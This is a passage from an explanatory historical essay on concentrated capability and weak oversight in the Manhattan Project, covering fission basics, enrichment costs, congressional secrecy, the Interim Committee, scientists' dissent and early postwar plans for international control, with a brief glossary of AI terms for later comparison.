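# Concentrated technical capability and accountable oversight in the development of nuclear weapons

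## What made nuclear capability so concentrated, and what would accountable oversight have meant?

The United States, with help from Britain and Canada, built the first nuclear weapons between 1942 and 1945 in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. A small group of officials, military officers and scientists ran the programme, and most of Congress, the public and nearly every other government did not know it existed. The United States dropped two of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No other country had a nuclear weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

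At first, the technical capability to build nuclear weapons was concentrated in the very few people or organisations that had the knowledge, plant and material. Oversight was also weak, for different reasons. Much of the concentration came from the physics and the size of the factories it required, but the physics did not determine who should have a say over the weapons.

### Fission and critical mass

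A neutron that strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium can split it, a process called fission. Each split releases a large amount of energy and, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Little Boy and Fat Man* (2014), two or more new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes more than one further fission, the number of fissions grows very fast in a chain reaction, which in a bomb is over in about a millionth of a second.

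Whether a chain reaction starts depends on what happens to the neutrons. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (Smyth, 1945), the American government's official account of the project, lists four possibilities in its chapter *Statement of the Problem*. A neutron may escape from the uranium, be absorbed by the uranium without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. The reaction sustains itself only if fission yields more spare neutrons than the other three processes lose.

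Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface, while fission produces them throughout the volume. Doubling a sphere's radius increases its surface fourfold and its volume eightfold, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount of material at which neutron gains and losses balance. Below it, no explosion of any size is possible, so, as Smyth pointed out, the bomb's designers could not practise on a miniature version.

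Natural uranium will not explode in any quantity, because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them down. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb can use. The fissile material in a bomb is either highly enriched uranium, from which most of the uranium-238 has been removed, or plutonium-239, which has to be manufactured. This material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, which is why international inspectors later came to count it by the kilogram.

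The basic idea was widely available. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published the theory of fission in an open journal in 1939. The following year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham whom Britain classed as enemy aliens, worked out that a bomb of uranium-235 was feasible. British authorities considered nuclear physics less sensitive than radar, so they let the two men work on it. Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at 0.6 kilograms, while the value now accepted for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is 46 kilograms. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, attributes the error mainly to their assumption that fast neutrons split uranium-235 about eight times as readily as they do. Their memorandum still persuaded the British government, and the committee that followed it up concluded in 1941 that a bomb was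 practicable. Around the same time, scientists in the United States, Britain and Germany independently realized that plutonium might also work.

### Two routes to a few kilograms of metal

Making the material was harder. The two uranium isotopes (variants of the element that differ in mass) are chemically identical, and their masses differ by little more than one per cent. In 1940 hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale, and they were easier to separate because one weighs twice as much as the other. American industry had produced only a few grams of uranium metal. In *Report of the Uranium Committee*, an early assessment for the American government, Compton gave three to five years as an optimistic estimate for separating enough uranium-235.

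General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, pursued uranium and plutonium in parallel. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee three plants enriched uranium, each exploiting the small difference in mass in its own way:

- K-25 pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more often. One barrier achieves almost nothing, so the plant needed thousands of stages.
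- Y-12 sent beams of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply.
- S-50, much the smallest, relied on the tendency of the lighter molecules to drift towards the hot side of a liquid.

The plutonium route avoided separating isotopes. At Hanford in Washington State, reactors ran a slow, controlled chain reaction in natural uranium embedded in graphite. Uranium-238 absorbed some of the neutrons and then decayed in two steps into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemical methods could separate the two. In 1942, however, the largest purified sample of plutonium compound weighed about two millionths of a gram, and one bomb would need roughly three billion times as much. According to Chadwick, substantial quantities of either material reached Los Alamos only from late 1944.

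The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), the designers never tested it because they had no more enriched uranium. The bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and only about 1.4 per cent of the metal underwent fission before the bomb blew itself apart, but the explosion was equal to about 15,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to compress about 6.2 kilograms of plutonium until it became critical, and released the equivalent of around 20,000 tons. In each bomb, a little under one kilogram of material underwent fission.

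The bill for these few kilograms shows where the difficulty lay. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time:

| Part of the project | Purpose | Cost (millions) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | $390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine and others | $103 | 5% |
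| Los Alamos | Designing and assembling the bombs | $74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | | $70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | $37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A reserve for the reactors | $27 | 1% |
| Total | | $1,890 | |

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) observes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of the project's spending went on plants for fissile material and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, which dominates most popular accounts. Nearly three quarters of the total went on building and equipping sites rather than running them. The planners had not foreseen such high construction costs. An early American estimate for building a separation plant was 50 to 100 million dollars, but the three at Oak Ridge cost about 770 million in total.

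The Manhattan Project's workforce is usually put at about 130,000 at its peak. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a figure of 125,310 for June 1944 in a once-secret personnel report. Many more people worked on the project over time because turnover was high (around a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month). The contractors made some 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

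### Why only a large state could do it, and why the lead was temporary

An atomic bomb programme was beyond any university, company or small country of the 1940s. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and labour force to those of the whole American car industry. Bohr had said that nobody could make a bomb without turning an entire country into a factory, and when he saw the project he reportedly told a colleague that the Americans had done just that. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Germany's physicists made mistakes but were not hopelessly far behind, and Wellerstein argues that what they understood matters much less than the fact that Germany never came near an industrial programme.

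On the other hand, the bomb cost little compared with the war. Its two billion dollars was under one per cent of what the United States spent on the war, and Brookings puts American spending on tanks at about three times the cost of the bomb. Any great power at peace could find that much if it had a reason to hurry. By one estimate that Wellerstein cites, the Soviet project employed about 600,000 people, a similar share of the population to the American project. A second country would also know from the start that an atomic bomb works, which was the most valuable fact.

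On 25 April 1945, before the United States had a bomb, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed Harry Truman, who had been President for less than two weeks. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) advised that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not be able to keep that position to itself indefinitely. Many scientists in many countries knew parts of the science, though few knew the whole process.

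Secrecy could therefore lengthen the lead but not make it permanent. It mainly protected the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants, since physicists abroad already knew most of the rest. It also kept Americans from learning what their own government was building. That was a choice, although the war provided strong reasons for it.

### Accountability and the four tests of oversight

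*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, such as a minister or an agency, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as a fine, a resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. This definition is narrower than common usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good government.

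Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, agree that accountability needs both information and sanctions, and add that neither is any use without some shared view of who has the right to judge. On the "delegation" view, that right belongs to those who entrusted the powerful with their power, while on the rival "participation" view it belongs to those affected by their decisions. World Bank officials, for example, answer to the governments that set it up, but critics complain that the Bank does not answer to the poor people whose lives its projects change. With the bomb, the gap between these two groups is about as wide as it can be, since an American President might answer fully to American voters while the inhabitants of Hiroshima would still have had no say.

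Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always operates after the fact, and they distinguish it from checks and balances, such as a President's veto over legislation, which stop an action before it happens. Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, though he counts the power to block a decision among its possible consequences. Accountability after the fact is very useful in most public business, because officials who expect it behave better. But with a weapon that can destroy a city in a second, it comes too late for the people with most at stake, so any worthwhile standard for nuclear weapons has to include the power to stop an action beforehand.

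Accountable oversight means review by a body, such as a committee, legislature or international agency, that is informed, is independent of the programme, can refuse or change it, and answers to the people affected.

1. *Was it informed?* Smyth opened his report by arguing that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and can discharge it wisely only if they are informed. The government released the report on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima.
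2. *Was it independent?* Bovens allows an official's own superior to count as a forum. A superior who has staked his career on the same project is a poor critic of it, so this test is stricter than his definition.
3. *Could it say no?* Advice that the programme's leaders may ignore does not pass.
4. *Did it answer to those affected?* In wartime no government will submit its weapons to the judgement of the enemy's population, so no bomb programme could have passed this in full. It is still possible to ask how far short a body fell, and whether anyone spoke for the people outside the room.

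A national audit office passes some of these tests and fails others. It is informed because it can read a ministry's books, and independent because the ministry does not control it. But Bovens notes that audit offices can usually expose waste and suggest improvements, yet cannot enforce them. Enforcement is left to parliament, so the office fails the third test. It meets the fourth only indirectly, through a parliament that voters elect.

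The list does not include fear of retaliation. States that restrain each other by threatening force are not holding each other to account in Grant and Keohane's sense, because neither has accepted the other's right to judge it. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it, may still restrain a government very effectively.

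### The security system of 1945

The closest thing to an international reviewing body was the United Nations, which governments had only just designed. Fifty states signed its Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The Charter was an attempt to create a working system of collective security, in which states agree to treat an attack on one as the concern of all and to act together against the attacker.

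UN members promised not to use or threaten force against one another, except in self-defence until the organisation could act. They gave the Security Council the main responsibility for peace and agreed to carry out its decisions. The Council originally had five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) and six others elected for two-year terms by the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote. If the Council found a threat to peace, it could order measures such as cutting off trade, and it could use armed force if those were inadequate. Members were to conclude agreements under Article 43 to supply it with troops and facilities, and a committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff would direct the troops.

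Decisions of substance needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so each of the five had a veto. The veto reflected a judgement that the organisation could not coerce a great power without starting a world war, and that the great powers would not join on any other terms. It also meant that the Council could never overrule one of the five on its own conduct, so in terms of the third test, the system exempted the states best able to build a bomb.

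The Charter does not mention nuclear weapons. The first test explosion was in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks after the signing, and the new weapon soon strained a scheme designed around armies, fleets and air squadrons.

### Three terms from AI development

Comparisons between this history and artificial intelligence use a few terms specific to AI. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run large models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can copy them like any other file.

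## Who knew about the Manhattan Project, and who could have stopped it?

Franklin Roosevelt could have stopped the American bomb project at any time until he died in April 1945, and Harry Truman could have stopped it after that, but almost nobody else could have. Most of the people who knew enough to object were running the project or working on it, and most of those responsible for questioning government spending did not know what the money was for.

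### From a letter to a production programme

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt warning that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb possible and that Germany might be pursuing one. The physicist Leo Szilard had written most of it, and Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, delivered it in October. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, Szilard and his colleagues thought the delay of more than two months meant the President did not take the threat seriously. Roosevelt replied to Einstein on 19 October that he had set up a committee of Sachs and representatives of the Army and Navy. By Sachs's account, the President understood the aim as making sure the Nazis "don't blow us up".

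Congress was funding this committee without knowing it existed. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) notes that the committee's modest costs were included in the budget of the Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory.

The larger decisions came two years later. On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt met Vice President Henry Wallace and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research. According to the National Constitution Center, Roosevelt asked Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and said he would find the money. Roosevelt limited policy questions to a few advisers, known as the Top Policy Group: Wallace, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and Harvard president James Conant. Smyth recorded that at a meeting on 16 December 1941, nine days after Pearl Harbor,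 the group learned that the President alone would handle international relations on the subject and that Bush would handle only technical liaison.

In June 1942 the group recommended building full-scale production plants and giving the construction to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security and the Manhattan Project* says the Army was chosen partly because the programme's leaders thought it best prepared to enforce secrecy. Roosevelt's approval, which turned American research into an American bomb, consists of the words "VB OK FDR" scrawled on the cover letter. The report underneath described the plants in great detail and estimated the power of the weapon, but it did not state the bomb's purpose, which might have been to deter a German bomb or to use the weapon first.

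### Groves and the compartments

Stimson put General Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942, under a new Military Policy Committee. Over the course of the war, four small bodies directed or advised the project:

| Body | Members | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top Policy Group (1941) | Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush, Conant | Advising Roosevelt on policy |
| Military Policy Committee (1942) | Bush (with Conant as his alternate), General Styer, Admiral Purnell | Supervising Groves |
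| Combined Policy Committee (1943) | Stimson, Bush and Conant for the United States, two members for Britain, one for Canada | Managing the partnership with Britain |
| Interim Committee (1945) | Stimson, Bush, Conant, Karl Compton, James Byrnes, Ralph Bard, William Clayton | Advising on use of the bomb and on post-war policy |

Bush and Conant had a place on all four. No serving member of Congress sat on any of them.

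Groves was formally subordinate to the committee, whose policies he carried out as executive officer. In practice he controlled most of what his superiors could read. Marshall and Stimson delivered the progress reports to Roosevelt by hand and then returned them to Groves, who kept the only file, as he explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). He also wrote there that the best available scientists and industrial leaders had reviewed the key phases of the work. Those reviews were useful, but they assessed whether the methods would succeed.

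Below the project's leadership, Groves relied on compartmentalisation, so each group of workers learned only what its task required. Workers were not to discuss their jobs with each other or with their families. Project staff avoided words such as "plutonium" and "fission" in dealings with outsiders, and the government asked newspapers, through its voluntary censorship code, not to print them. This secrecy made spying harder, but it also meant that very few people could understand the project as a whole, which anyone would need to do before deciding whether to object to it.

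The Manhattan Project leaked more than Admiral William Leahy suggested when he called the bomb "the best kept secret of the entire war", a remark that the U.S. Army's history of the decision to use it repeats. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, summarising the project's official history, reports that security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons about the devastating energy in small quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the theme to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Such leaks gave nobody a say in the project, because a churchgoer who had heard of uranium-235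 still knew nothing about the factories in Tennessee and had nobody to ask.

### Where the money came from

The American constitution gives Congress control of public spending, so outsiders were most likely to learn about the project through its need for money. Until 1944 the War Department avoided this risk by using funds that Congress had already approved. This was not difficult, because wartime budgets consisted largely of lump sums with few separate items. Most of the money came from two accounts, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production".

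By early 1944 the existing funds were no longer enough. In February Stimson, Marshall and Bush went to see the three leaders of the House of Representatives: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. In Groves's account of the meeting, published in 1962 and quoted by Pry, Stimson went through the spending and the construction schedule, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Bush described the science. The congressmen approved "without reservation" and said that the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation. They then agreed on a procedure:

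1. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where in the spending bill it had placed the request.
2. Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin.
3. All three leaders would assure a handful of appropriators that Stimson and Marshall had explained the items to them, and would ask for no questions.
4. Everyone else in Congress would hear only the most general reasons.

Four senators had a similar briefing in June: Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations. One received his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. The journalist Catie Edmondson, who wrote about the episode for the *New York Times* in 2024, gives this detail in the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Thomas recalled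 in his memoirs that he had never heard the word "fission" before that day. Congress then approved about 800 million dollars under the heading of expediting production. Edmondson read the floor debates in both houses and found nobody asking what the money was for.

Seven members of Congress therefore knew, three of 435 in the House and four of 96 in the Senate. That is 1.3 per cent of the total. Groves named these seven in his memorandum of April 1945, though accounts of Edmondson's work sometimes say eight. The historian Barton Bernstein complained that Edmondson's article contained errors and that historians had long known most of what it presented as new. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) quotes him at length.

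A larger group of members outside the seven knew the project's size but not its purpose. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson described their mood to Stimson in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated 25 February. Two weeks earlier, he had asked a House subcommittee for permission to move money into the "Expediting Production" account. He told its members in closed session that the Manhattan District was extremely secret and important and, when they asked, that it had already cost 1.2 billion dollars. He declined to answer several other questions, and the members raised no objection.

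Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was less obliging. He often turned up at army sites to look for waste, and he had been trying to visit the project for a year. On 24 February he told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the public's money was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. By his own account, Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting two senators and two congressmen tour the main plants, provided the leadership picked discreet ones.

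Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge. Roosevelt approved the visit but died before it took place, so Truman had to approve it again. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises treating this claim with caution. In 1947 Senator Millard Tydings told a similar story, which may have been embellished, in which Marshall asked a committee for a billion dollars without questions and the members wondered whether that would be enough.

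Pry argues that historians have underrated Congress, because the project could not have gone ahead without the seven leaders who took responsibility for its funding. He has a point, since leaders of both parties were told what the weapon was and agreed to fund it. But they were told in 1944, and Groves's superiors had decided to build the three great plants in December 1942. By the time Rayburn learned of the bomb, refusing would have meant abandoning factories already under construction. The leaders approved the project and promised to keep their colleagues from asking questions, but they did not review it.

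### Senator Truman's inquiry

The best chance of an outside investigation came in 1943. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a committee that looked for waste and profiteering in war contracts, and it had noticed the very large Hanford plant near Pasco in Washington State. When Truman began asking about the plant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him on 17 June and said it was part of a very important secret development. Truman cut him short, saying that if the plant had a specific purpose and Stimson thought it was all right, "that's all I need to know." HISTORY.com's *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (2009) quotes the conversation.

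In a July 1943 letter to a former Senate colleague, Truman mentioned hearing that the Pasco plant would make a terrific explosion for a secret weapon. According to Patterson's memorandum, the committee also once decided to visit Pasco, but the War Department refused. The committee had the legal power to call witnesses and could have challenged the refusal publicly, but Truman chose to trust Stimson.

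Truman became Vice President in January 1945, and Roosevelt still did not tell him about the project, although Wallace, his predecessor, had sat on the Top Policy Group. Stimson mentioned a new explosive of enormous power on 12 April, the evening Truman became President. The full briefing came on 25 April and lasted no more than 45 minutes, according to Wellerstein in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Groves brought a report of more than 20 pages covering the physics, the plants, the British, the uranium supply and the plan of operations. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like reading papers. Stimson replied that he could not put it more concisely, because "this is a big project." Groves was relieved that Truman, who had investigated wasteful war spending as a senator, showed no concern about the money.

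### A veto for Britain

Besides the President, only the British government had a formal right to block the use of the bomb. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, which settled a dispute over how much the Americans would share with British scientists. They promised that neither country would use the bomb against the other, that neither would pass information about it to anyone else without the other's consent, and that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent."

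Roosevelt made this remarkable concession without Congress. Groves's memorandum shows that the project's leaders had thought about the law. Groves reported that a study of the Constitution, court decisions and earlier Presidents' practice had clearly established Roosevelt's power to act alone on a related 1944 agreement to buy up uranium ore. Nobody outside the programme had a chance to contest that conclusion.

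Britain's veto turned out to be a formality. On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee (1945), meeting at the Pentagon, that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. The committee took note of this, and the minutes contain no sign of a debate about whether Britain should agree or on what conditions.

Roosevelt treated his own advisers in much the same way. In September 1944 he and Churchill discussed post-war cooperation on the bomb without the American officials who had studied the matter. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush wrote that he was "much disturbed" by this and that the President seemed to have only partly thought the subject through.

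### After Germany dropped out

Fear of a German bomb had started the project and justified its urgency. In November 1944 the Allied intelligence mission Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were still in the early stages of research. Groves wanted firmer proof and had it by April 1945, when his men seized most of Germany's uranium ore. At the briefing on 25 April, he and Stimson told Truman that no other country then had the resources to make a bomb, according to HISTORY.com's *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (2009).

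There is no sign that any of the official bodies asked, at that point, whether the United States still needed the weapon and what for. In his memorandum for the briefing, Groves wrote that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan," which implied that the weapon's purpose had not changed.

The Military Policy Committee discussed targets in May 1943 and preferred a Japanese fleet, reasoning that the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might "perhaps, after mature consideration", use the bomb against the Japanese. But Groves later recalled that Roosevelt asked him that December whether a bomb could be ready for Germany, so the President had apparently not settled on Japan. The project's purpose changed from insurance against Hitler to ending the war in the Pacific, but nobody proposed the change at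 a meeting where others could argue against it.

The new purpose was a serious one, since Japan was still fighting and American planners expected an invasion to kill a great many people. A review in early 1945 might well have concluded that the work should go on, but the people best placed to hold one were busy with other work. On 28 May 1945, three weeks after Germany's surrender, Stimson wrote in his diary that he would now make the bomb his "primary occupation", according to *Four Days in May*.

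Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany would not build one, he asked to leave, and he was gone by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. By his own account, security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his reasons could not persuade anyone else.

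### The Interim Committee

In early May 1945, with Truman's approval, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb until Congress could create a permanent body. Its members were Stimson, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who represented Truman. A Scientific Panel of Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton (Karl's brother) advised the committee.

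The Interim Committee was the nearest thing to a review board that the project had, and most of its advice came from insiders. Bush and Conant had been promoting the bomb since 1941, and all four members of the scientific panel worked on it. For a second opinion, the committee met industrialists on 1 June, including executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, according to Atomic Archive. Three of those companies were running the project's main plants.

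The committee spent most of its time on what would happen after the war. Its agenda did not include whether to use the bomb. Over lunch on 31 May, members discussed showing the Japanese a harmless demonstration first, a conversation Lawrence remembered as lasting perhaps ten minutes. They worried that the bomb might fail, or that the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the area. On 1 June the committee advised Stimson that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson took this advice to Truman on 6 June.

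One committee member, Bard, changed his mind. On 27 June he wrote to Stimson's office that Japan should have two or three days' warning and that the United States should consider its reputation for fair play. His memorandum did not change the plan. Bard was one of the few committee members with no stake in the project, though that may not be why he changed his mind.

### What the Chicago scientists wrote, and who read it

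The most organised dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where the main work on plutonium was largely finished and people had time to think about the consequences.

The Franck Report, completed on 11 June 1945 by a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make the United States lose the trust it needed for any later agreement on atomic weapons. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. Franck took the report to Washington the next day, failed to see Stimson, and left it with his staff. Arthur Compton added a covering note pointing out that the report did not consider the lives that using the bomb might save. The question went to the Scientific Panel, which replied on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration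 likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It is unclear whether all four panel members, or Stimson, ever read the report itself. The public first saw it in May 1946.

On 12 July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists on what to do with the bomb:

- 15 per cent favoured using it in whatever way was militarily most effective.
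- 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use.
- 26 per cent wanted an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives watching.
- 11 per cent would have demonstrated the bomb publicly but not used it in the war.
- 2 per cent would have kept it secret and not used it.

The poll is ambiguous because it did not specify whether a "military demonstration in Japan" meant an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a city. Supporters of the bombing could count 61 per cent for military use in some form, while opponents could count 85 per cent for something short of immediate full use. Compton passed the results to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, on 24 July.

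Szilard, who had helped to start work on the bomb in 1939, wrote a petition to the President. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller declined to circulate an earlier version after talking to Oppenheimer. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, as the rules required. Compton had it by 19 July, Nichols by 24 July and Groves by 25 July, the day the military completed the order to attack. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad after the Potsdam Conference, and he never saw it.

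So the objections travelled upwards through the people they criticised. Groves did not need to suppress the petition, only to be slow with it.

### The defence, and the four tests

There are good arguments for the way Roosevelt ran the project. An open debate in Congress would have revealed to Germany and Japan that the Americans thought a bomb feasible, and the Allies did not debate the Normandy landings in public either. The German threat was plausible until the end of 1944. Voters had elected Roosevelt, the Constitution made him commander-in-chief, and Congress had chosen to give the War Department money in large lump sums. Bush argued in 1949 that politicians get to Congress by knowing whom to trust, and that in this case their leaders trusted Stimson.

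These arguments justify keeping the secret from the public and most of Congress. They do less to explain why no small outside group, sworn to secrecy, was assigned to ask whether the project still made sense. Telling outsiders was risky. Rayburn once caught one of the seven apparently telling a reporter about the money, and had to appeal to the reporter's patriotism to keep it out of the paper. But the reporter kept quiet, and so did the others. By 1945, the argument about Germany no longer applied either.

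The Top Policy Group was informed about the project, and seven members of Congress knew of it in outline. It is less clear that the President was properly informed. After talking to Stimson about targets, Truman wrote in his journal on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one", and that the object would be soldiers and sailors rather than women and children. Most scholars do not take the entry at face value, but Wellerstein argues that Truman had misunderstood what he was approving. If Wellerstein is right, the only American with the authority to stop the attack did not know that its target, Hiroshima, was a city.

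*Was it independent?* No. Bush and Conant supervised a project they had advocated, and Groves kept the files.

The President could block decisions about the bomb. Truman backed Stimson's decision to remove Kyoto from the target list, which Groves still regarded as interference nearly 20 years later, and on 10 August he told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Britain had the right to refuse consent but did not use it. The Interim Committee could only advise, and Congress could have cut off the money only if it had known about the project.

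*Did the project answer to those affected?* Roosevelt stood for re-election in November 1944, but voters could not judge him on a programme they did not know about. More than 1,000 people lived on the land that became Oak Ridge. Pry records that the government gave them 34 dollars an acre and three weeks to leave, without explaining why to them or to the governor of Tennessee. Bard, who wanted to give the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki a few days' warning, and the scientists in Chicago came closest to speaking for them.

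## Why did the attempt to place the bomb under international control fail?

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept a period in which its safety depended on the other's good faith, and nobody found a way to abolish nuclear weapons without such a period. In 1946, American officials drew up an ambitious plan for an international body to own the world's uranium mines and every plant that made fissile material. By the time a United Nations commission voted on a version of the plan that December, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

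### From Bohr's appeals to a UN commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the idea of international control before the bomb was built. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. In a memorandum for Roosevelt, he predicted an arms race and called for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". The memorandum did not specify how countries would check on one another, in what order they would act, or what would happen to existing plants.

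Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt, who disliked disagreeing with people to their faces, let Bohr leave believing he had made an impact. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the control negotiations, reports that Roosevelt mostly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk.

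Bush and Conant, both insiders, gave Stimson similar advice in September 1944. They thought another country could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the world's uranium. They proposed sharing the science with everyone, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections.

Stimson changed his mind several times. In December 1944 he wanted a real concession in return for atomic information, such as a more liberal government in the Soviet Union, which Stalin was never going to grant. By September 1945 he had dropped this condition. In a memorandum of 11 September, which he presented to the cabinet just before he retired, he proposed a covenant between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not develop a bomb, and in return the other two would share the peaceful uses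 of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. He included no safeguards or penalties, and explained the idea so unclearly that some of those present thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada publicly committed to international control, arguing that the new weapons were uniquely destructive, that there was no adequate defence against them, and that no country could keep a monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. He found that it did not, and in December he took a proposal to Moscow. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly authorised in January 1946. Byrnes had fought to keep this diplomacy away from Congress, and some of the powerful members he excluded later undermined it.

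### Why inspectors would not be enough

The United States now had a forum but no plan to put before it. Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, with Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy as members. The committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal agency that produced electricity), chaired them. The others were Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. They worked almost full time for more than seven weeks. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and drafted most of the text.

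*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The State Department published it on 28 March 1946 as a basis for public discussion. This was a considerable change from the secrecy of the war years, even though the consultants who wrote it had to leave out some of the facts they had relied on.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report started from the obvious idea that countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Its board of consultants unanimously rejected this idea because, for much of the way from the mine to the bomb, a country that wants nuclear power does the same things as a country that wants weapons. An inspector in a nationally owned enrichment plant would therefore have to work out what its owners intended to do with the product.

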